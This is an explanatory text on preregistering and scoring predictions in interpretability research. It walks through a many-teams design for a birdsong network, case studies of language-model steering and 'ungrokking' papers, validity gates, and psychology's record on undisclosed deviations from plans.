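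Agents may be more useful for building a multiverse than for imitating a crowd. In Gao and Xiao's second experiment, one agent listed the possible choices in a published study, another rejected invalid options before seeing any results, and a third ran the remaining combinations. This cost $28 to $96 for each of ten studies from a management journal. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. Gao and Xiao kept the studies anonymous to protect their authors, so outsiders cannot check whether the alternatives were reasonable. The experiments also used ordinary datasets, so they don't show how agents would behave on activations.

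### A worked design for the buzzing note

The plan below is an illustration of how organisers could give the claim about the buzzing note to human teams.

| Part of the design | Entry |
|---|---|
| Common question | In recordings with the buzzing note, how far does the predicted number of chicks fall, on average, when the network's internal response to the note is removed and everything else is left alone? |
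| Teams | 35 recruited, so that about 30 finish |
| Materials for every team | The network, 4,000 recordings with the time of every buzzing note, and the same allowance of computing time |
| Held by the organisers | 500 recordings with the note, from males and woods that appear nowhere in the teams' material |
| Practice network | A copy with an added circuit that raises the prediction by 0.3 whenever an artificial click occurs |
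| Each team submits | Code that removes the response to the note, code that removes the response to the click, its reading of the question, and the options it considered |
| Contact between teams | None until every team has submitted |

Uncommon methods are more likely to appear when more teams take part. If one analyst in ten would choose a method, the chance that none of 30 teams uses it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With ten teams, the chance is 35%. Recruiting 35 teams would leave about 30 if withdrawals were similar to those in the football project, where 33 teams submitted a first report and 29 a final one. Volunteers are not a random sample of researchers, so the organisers should record each team's experience and usual methods.

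The practice network serves as a positive control. Removing the response to the click should lower the prediction by 0.3, and a team passes if its code lowers it by 0.2 to 0.4. The organisers don't tell the teams the true figure. They publish the results of teams that fail but don't count those results in the verdict.

The organisers then run each team's code once on the 500 held-out recordings and calculate the average fall with its 95% interval. They report the median fall across teams and the range of the middle half of the teams. They should not treat the 30 estimates as independent replications, because whatever is unusual about these 500 recordings affects all of them. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the usual formula for independent results would give their average a standard error of 0.009, which is too small. To get an interval for the median that accounts for the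 shared recordings, the organisers can repeatedly resample the males, recalculate every team's estimate and take the median each time.

They also compare the edits in pairs, using the error measure from the study of features across autoencoder seeds. Two edits match if the error is at most 0.25 whichever of the two serves as the reference. The organisers register these rules, applied from the top, with 0.2 again as the smallest fall of interest:

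| Result among the teams that pass the practice test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 teams pass | No verdict |
| At least 80% of the intervals lie wholly below 0.2 | Refuted |
| At least 80% lie wholly above 0.2, and at least 80% of the teams have edits that all match one another | Effect and mechanism agreed |
| At least 80% lie wholly above 0.2, but fewer edits match | Effect agreed, mechanism open |
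| Anything else | The answer depends on the analysis, or the data are too imprecise |

If the mechanism is still unclear, the organisers can cut the buzzing note out of new recordings, fill the gap with background noise from the same wood, and see how much each prediction changes. An edit that removes the network's response to the note should change each recording's prediction by a similar amount. If the rival edits do equally well on this test too, the organisers should publish both explanations.

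## Scoring the predictions and reporting departures from the plan

A researcher who has assigned a verdict to every possible result can score her predictions in minutes by comparing each result with the threshold it had to reach. In practice, teams still have to decide how to handle narrow misses, tests that broke down and checks they added late.

Two interpretability studies from 2026 published enough detail for readers to follow those decisions. Like the shorter cases in this section, both test claims about networks rather than about the world. Both teams kept their plans in their own repositories instead of an independent registry, which makes the dates harder to confirm.

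### Wrong signs in five language models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* examines a common mistake in multi-step mathematics, in which a language model writes one wrong sign but does the rest of the calculation correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus. The team asked where in the network the model settles on a sign, and whether changing the activations there would change the sign.

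The team gave five open models two tasks, calculating determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integrating by parts. It replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured, at every layer, how strongly the activations favoured the sign the model had written. In most errors this preference peaked in the last quarter of the network. The team used 1,000 discovery cases to choose a few late layers in each model, a direction *d* that separates minus from plus, and the pass thresholds. It kept 2,253 other cases, both errors and correct solutions, for the test.

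To steer a model, the team edited the activations *x* at two late layers:

new x = x − α(x · d)d

If *d* has length 1, a dose of α = 1 removes the part of *x* that lies along *d*. The strongest dose, α = 3, reverses that part and doubles its size. The last two columns below show how many held-out errors changed sign at that dose, among those where the model had written a minus.

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Determinant errors flipped | Integration errors flipped |
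|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Qwen | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Llama | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Mistral | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |

Random directions of the same size flipped one error in 923 across both sets of cases, so the direction matters. Phi-4 is the exception that gives the paper its title. It determined the sign as late as any other model, but the edit changed almost nothing.

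Phi-4 probably resisted the fixed dose because its preference for its signs was very strong. On determinant errors, the median preference was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one, and about 15 layers contributed to it. When the team adjusted the dose to each case in an exploratory follow-up, about half the cases flipped.

In Llama, the edit reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs, so it doesn't specifically repair mistakes. This suggests that the direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong".

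The paper's general explanation is that layers that always push towards minus should yield to the edit, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen should resist it. None of the registered predictions tested this. Llama is a counterexample, because the paper classes it as a pure amplifier but 13 of its 14 integration errors flipped.

### What 23 out of 29 means

The team registered six predictions for each model, covering how late the decision occurs, which layers write the sign, whether the direction separates minus from plus, and what several interventions would do. It withdrew one prediction for Gemma on the day it committed the plan, before measuring anything, which left 29. It scored 23 as confirmed, five as near-misses and one as a miss.

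The bars differed between models, as the prediction about steering shows. (The scorecard uses different denominators from the table above, so the percentages don't match exactly.)

| Model | Bar for determinant errors at the strongest dose | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | At least 5% flip | 27% |
| Mistral | At least 20% flip | 58% |
| Llama | The preference for the written sign falls, and falls further as the dose rises | 44% |
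| Qwen | Same as Llama | 24% |
| Phi-4 | At most 10% flip | 4% |

Phi-4's resistance counts as a pass because the team had predicted it, and the prediction could have failed. But a flip rate of 7% would have counted as successful steering on Gemma and as resistance on Phi-4, and Llama and Qwen could have passed without a single flip. Phi-4's preference fell by 8.0 logits on average, more than Llama's 7.2, so a threshold based on that fall barely distinguishes models that the edit steers from models that it doesn't. The flip rates are far enough apart to support the paper's conclusion regardless of the thresholds.

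The rules for lateness varied too. Gemma's plan counted only peaks in about the last tenth of the network as late, while the other plans counted those in the last quarter. Gemma reached 43%, short of the required 50%. Phi-4 and Mistral each met the threshold in their plans on determinants and narrowly missed it on integration. The team scored Mistral as a near-miss but Phi-4 as confirmed, because Phi-4's plan based the verdict on the pooled cases.

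One of the 23 passes is Llama's steering result, which the team added after committing the plan and labelled exploratory. Without it, the score is 22 of 28. The count also excludes a separate plan for Llama's integration errors, which met 11 of its 12 criteria. Adding that plan to the full count would give 34 of 41. The pass rate is close to 80% in each case.

A discrepancy over Gemma's layers matters more. According to the scorecard, the plan named layers 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The main text says the team chose 58 and 60 from the discovery data. Gemma's only confirmed prediction rests on 18 flips, the same number the steering tables report for layers 58 and 60. If the scorecard's history is right, that prediction may have been confirmed using a layer the team chose after seeing held-out results. Readers can settle the question by checking the original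 commit, and this is a good reason to publish one.

### A rule that a model learned and lost

*Natural Ungrokking* follows a small language model during training. By step 925, the model completed sentences such as "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he" 94% of the time. By step 3,500, its accuracy had fallen to nearly zero, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. It still completed "Tom cried because" perfectly. The researchers concluded that the more common "he" had displaced the rule, and that the model had not lost the sentence pattern.

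All nine runs on simple children's stories kept the rule, and none of the nine on web text did. The researchers attributed the difference to how often examples of the rule appear in each text, and tested this by editing the text. The table groups their registered predictions and shows whether any of the falsifying results they had named occurred.

| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
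|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | None registered |
| Which rules survive in which text | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Larger public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None registered |
| Theory of a critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Mechanism inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
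| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None registered |
| New kinds of sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 triggered |

When the researchers changed every "she" that supported the rule in the stories to "he", the rule disappeared in all three runs. They expected to restore it by adding supporting sentences to the web text at the density found in the stories. This failed in every run, even at three times that density, and triggered a falsifier. The paper's main finding, that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, therefore comes partly from a failed prediction. One web run triggered the other falsifier by ending at 77% accuracy, although the researchers had assumed that all of them would end below 50%.

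The researchers scored strictly, counting a prediction about a public model as a failure when it missed its threshold by 0.008. The sign-error study might have recorded that result as a near-miss. Before reading any results of the main text-editing experiments, the researchers wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone and checked that it agreed with the first on invented data. They also trained 18 models that they have never examined and registered two predictions about them for a later replication.

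The total still depends on how the predictions are counted. The researchers predicted that the added sentences would both restore the behaviour and turn an internal measure positive. Only the internal measure changed as predicted. The table counts this as one failure and one pass, but the paper's separate tally for those experiments counts it as a single failed prediction.

### Validity gates

A validity gate is a condition, fixed in advance, that must hold before anyone can score a prediction. *Natural Ungrokking* used two kinds. One checks that the measuring instrument works. The researchers measured the preference for "she" after girls' names as

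margin = average of (log probability of "she" − log probability of "he")

A run counted as valid only if this margin reached 0.5 at some point, meaning that "she" was about 1.65 times as likely as "he". A group of three runs received a verdict on the margin only if at least two were valid. Without these requirements, the researchers might have tried to date the loss of a preference that had never formed.

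The other kind of gate checks that an intervention did not cause general damage. When the researchers changed 64.5% of the supporting pronouns, the model lost the rule in all three runs, as they had predicted. But in two of the runs it had also stopped using "a" and "an" correctly, which the edit was not meant to affect. The gate therefore made unscoreable both predictions about that dose that would otherwise have passed.

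This is how a gate should work, and the researchers lost two passes because of it. But a team can also use a gate to excuse failures if it writes the gate after seeing the results, because it can usually find something wrong with a disappointing run and so have a respectable reason to discard the result.

A registered gate can still favour the claim if it depends on the outcome. The margin gate excludes runs in which the preference for "she" never became strong, which are likely to include those where trying to restore the rule had the least effect. At triple density the margin ended at −0.28 on average, which doesn't look like a restoration, but no run passed the gate, so the prediction about the margin was unscoreable rather than failed. A gate based on a positive control avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

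Gates can also disable a falsifier. The timing experiment's falsifier could be triggered only if at least two of the three early runs had a valid margin, and just one did. As the researchers note, the fact that it wasn't triggered is therefore little evidence for the prediction.

Readers can calculate how much the eight unscoreable predictions could change the pass rate. Leaving them out gives 22/34, or 65%. The rate would be 52% if all eight had failed and 71% if all had passed. A paper should report the result behind each closed gate so that readers can see whether it favored the prediction. A plan can also set a limit, for example that the study will draw no conclusion if more than a quarter of its predictions are unscoreable.

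### Why a pass count says little on its own

Some criteria are certain to be met. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four for its explanation of a small network that checks brackets. The explanation consisted of the network's own weights, rearranged and labelled, so the criterion that compared the two sets of weights was bound to pass. Two others compared the predicted and measured effects of removing components, but the prediction method is mathematically guaranteed to match the measurement apart from rounding. Only the comparison of the network's behaviour with the correct algorithm could fail, and it missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. Reporting that three of the four criteria passed would be accurate but misleading, and the author warns readers not to treat the automatic passes as evidence. The criteria failed when he applied them across separately trained networks, where passing was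 not guaranteed.

Other thresholds are easy to meet by chance. *Natural Ungrokking* predicted that more editing would do more damage to the rule about "she", and required a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower over four doses. Four results in random order would meet that threshold one time in six. For the second rule, the researchers predicted that average accuracy would fall at every step over six doses. Random order would produce that result only once in 720 attempts, yet each prediction counts as one pass.

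Random order is also a weak rival. Most people would expect a model to lose a rule if its training text contradicts the rule every time. A pass is informative to the extent that the claim makes it likely and the best rival makes it unlikely:

strength of a pass = probability of passing if the claim is true / probability of passing if the rival is true

The strength is 1.125 if these probabilities are 90% and 80%, and 9 if they are 90% and 10%. Strengths multiply when predictions are independent, so about 19 passes of the first kind are as strong as one of the second.

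The exact wording of a criterion can decide whether a prediction passes. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier words. They predicted that a signal would have two peaks in at least half of the places they examined, and counted a place if three of four statistical tests agreed. Between 87% and 100% of places qualified. If they had required all four tests to agree, only 42% of places in one model would have qualified, and the prediction would have failed for that model.

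Setting a high threshold in advance makes a failed prediction easy to recognize. Jiang and Zhang also looked for the units that respond most to the start of a text. They predicted that the units picked out by at least three of four alternative measures would overlap with their own set by more than 0.4 (units in both sets divided by units in either). For two sets of 100 units, this means sharing more than 57. The measured overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, or about 13 to 26 shared units. Without the threshold, they could have accurately described this overlap as "above chance". They reported that the choice of units depends on the measure.

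Setting an upper limit on a prediction also stops researchers from counting a larger effect than they predicted as a success. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) studied merging two specialised models by adding both models' changes to the original model they share. He erased a signal of interference between the two and predicted that later layers would rebuild 30% to 95% of it. After early erasure, they rebuilt at least 99%, so the prediction failed. Zhu also counted a replication check as a failure when it missed its limit by 0.1%, and two of his three main expectations were wrong.

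Zhu kept his predictions in a versioned log that he released with the code, and he attached probabilities to some of them, including 55% for a conjecture that failed. Recording probabilities takes little effort and shows how likely the researcher thought each prediction was to pass. A researcher who gives ten predictions a 95% chance and ten a 40% chance expects 13.5 passes, so 14 out of 20 would be unremarkable. Readers also need a complete list of the predictions. Zhu reports 81 in his abstract but refers to the outcomes of "all fourteen" in his reproducibility statement, perhaps meaning a core set.

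### Tests added after the plan

Useful questions often arise only after the first results. In *Natural Ungrokking*, the researchers wondered whether the added sentences had failed because a third of them arrived after the model had already lost the rule. After reading the first results but before starting any new runs, they registered an amendment that left the original failure in place and added a test of this explanation. They also wrote down what they would conclude from each possible outcome. Concentrating the sentences early in training did not work either. In one run, accuracy reached 100% while the sentences were arriving and fell again after they stopped.

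The researchers also checked whether they had added too little evidence compared with the competing use of "he". At the matched density, "she" outnumbered "he" by 3,565 to 1 after the added names, compared with 7.9 to 1 in the stories where the rule survived. They labelled this calculation post hoc because they devised it after knowing the results. It is still convincing, because it rules out a specific objection and left them little freedom to choose a flattering answer.

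Post hoc results need more caution when they support a hypothesis that failed its registered test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined the stored examples used to test feature labels. Most were short excerpts centred on the word where the feature was most active, so a rule that always picked the middle word scored well without reading the label. The registered question was whether this flaw distorts the ranking of features. Under the plan, harm would count as shown if scores on the stored excerpts correlated clearly more strongly with the middle-word rule than with scores on ordinary text. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with ordinary text, so the verdict was "ranking harm not shown".

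A later comparison found that 44 of 49 features scored higher on the stored excerpts than on ordinary text. The paper labels this comparison post hoc and notes that the excerpts also differed in length and composition, so the flaw may not be the cause. It keeps the registered verdict as the answer to the registered question. It also notes that the harm test had no positive control on real data, so it might have missed a partial distortion.

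### Psychology's record on deviations

Psychologists have checked how often authors follow their plans and disclose departures from them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans without deviation. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, nine disclosed none, and the rest disclosed some. The deviations mainly concerned sample sizes, rules for excluding data and statistical analyses.

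These were some of the first preregistered studies in the field, so inexperience may explain part of the result. But later work by van den Akker and colleagues found similar problems in much larger samples. Their *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. More than half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, more than half added at least one, and about a fifth changed a predicted direction. The paper did not find enough evidence that the added or changed hypotheses were more likely to be significant, so carelessness and vague plans may be as much to blame as a wish for better results.

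*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker et al., 2024) assessed 300 studies and found that many plans lacked the detail needed to carry out the study, and that undisclosed deviations were common. More detailed templates tended to produce more usable plans. No comparable audit of interpretability studies appears to exist. Such an audit would be easier to carry out, because numerical thresholds and public commits leave less to interpret.

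A paper can also claim that an analysis was registered when it was not. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 effects and repeated each other's studies, and that 86% of the replications succeeded. It credited rigorous methods, including preregistration. Bak-Coleman and Devezer compared the paper with the project's records and challenged its claims. The project had begun as an investigation of whether effects shrink when scientists repeat a study.

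*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors found that the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, contrary to what they wrote in the paper. The editors also upheld concerns that the authors had misstated the project's original hypotheses, chosen outcomes with knowledge of the data and reported results incompletely. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the other concerns.

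The individual experiments had registered plans, but the analysis that combined them into a claim about replicability did not. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by registering 30 predictions about single layers, then drawing a general conclusion that none of those predictions tests.

### When a departure is justified

Departing from a plan can be better than following it exactly. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens describes five situations in which researchers may have good reason to deviate. The examples below come from the birdsong study.

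| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| An unforeseen event | A storm destroys the recorders in one of the woods |
| An error in the plan | The plan says to discard quiet recordings but should say noisy ones |
| Missing information | The plan has no rule for two males singing at once |
| A violated assumption | The planned interval assumes symmetrical errors, but the errors are heavily skewed |
| A false background hypothesis | A check shows that setting feature 88 to zero leaves most of the network's response to the note intact |

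A researcher in one of these situations still has to justify the change. Lakens asks researchers to judge how the deviation affects the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. A test is severe if it would probably have shown the claim to be false if the claim were false. An inference is valid if the measurements bear on the claim in the way the researcher says they do. A deviation is easiest to defend when it improves validity and leaves the test just as severe.

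Suppose the researcher discovers that a generator was running during 40 of her recordings. If she discards them before the network has processed any held-out recordings, she improves the measurement and has no chance to favour her claim. If she notices the generator only after those 40 recordings have weakened the result, the reason for discarding them is just as good, but readers will wonder whether she would have looked for generators in recordings that supported her claim. She should then report the result with and without them. If she lowers the smallest fall of interest from 0.2 to 0.15 because the measured fall was 0.17, she makes the test easier to pass without making it more valid.

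*Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows how validity and severity can conflict. The author originally planned to use the slope of the network's output at a single point to predict the effect of removing a component. In three of five networks, these predictions ran opposite to the measured effects. He switched to a method that adds up the slopes along a path. The new method is more accurate, but within a single network it is guaranteed to agree with the measurement, so the change improved validity and removed all severity. He explains this change, and also describes replacing a hand-written explanation with one built from the network's own weights. Yet he calls a different change, to a training setting, the project's "one deviation", which could leave readers with the wrong count of changes to the plan.

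A short log prevents that. For each deviation, the researcher records what the plan said, what she did instead, the date, which results anyone on the team had seen by then, and why she made the change. If the original analysis is still possible, she adds its result beside the new one.

### Questions for a paper that calls itself preregistered

Readers can answer most of these questions from the paper and its plan. If the author makes that impossible, readers have a reason to doubt the paper.

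- Where is the plan, and does anyone besides the authors vouch for its date?
- What had the authors already seen on that date, including results from similar models?
- Does the plan contain the claim in the title and abstract, or only smaller claims that the authors later combined?
- How many predictions does the plan list, and does the paper give a verdict on every one?
- Could each prediction have failed? What would a random direction, an untrained network or the best rival explanation have scored?
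- Did every model face the same bar? If not, did the authors explain the differences before they had the results?
- How many predictions were unscoreable, and which way did their results point?
- Does the total include exploratory checks, or count one prediction twice?
- Do the layers, thresholds, exclusions and sample sizes in the paper match those in the plan? It is worth checking a few directly, because many authors don't list all their deviations.
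- Which tests did the authors add later, and does the main conclusion survive without them?
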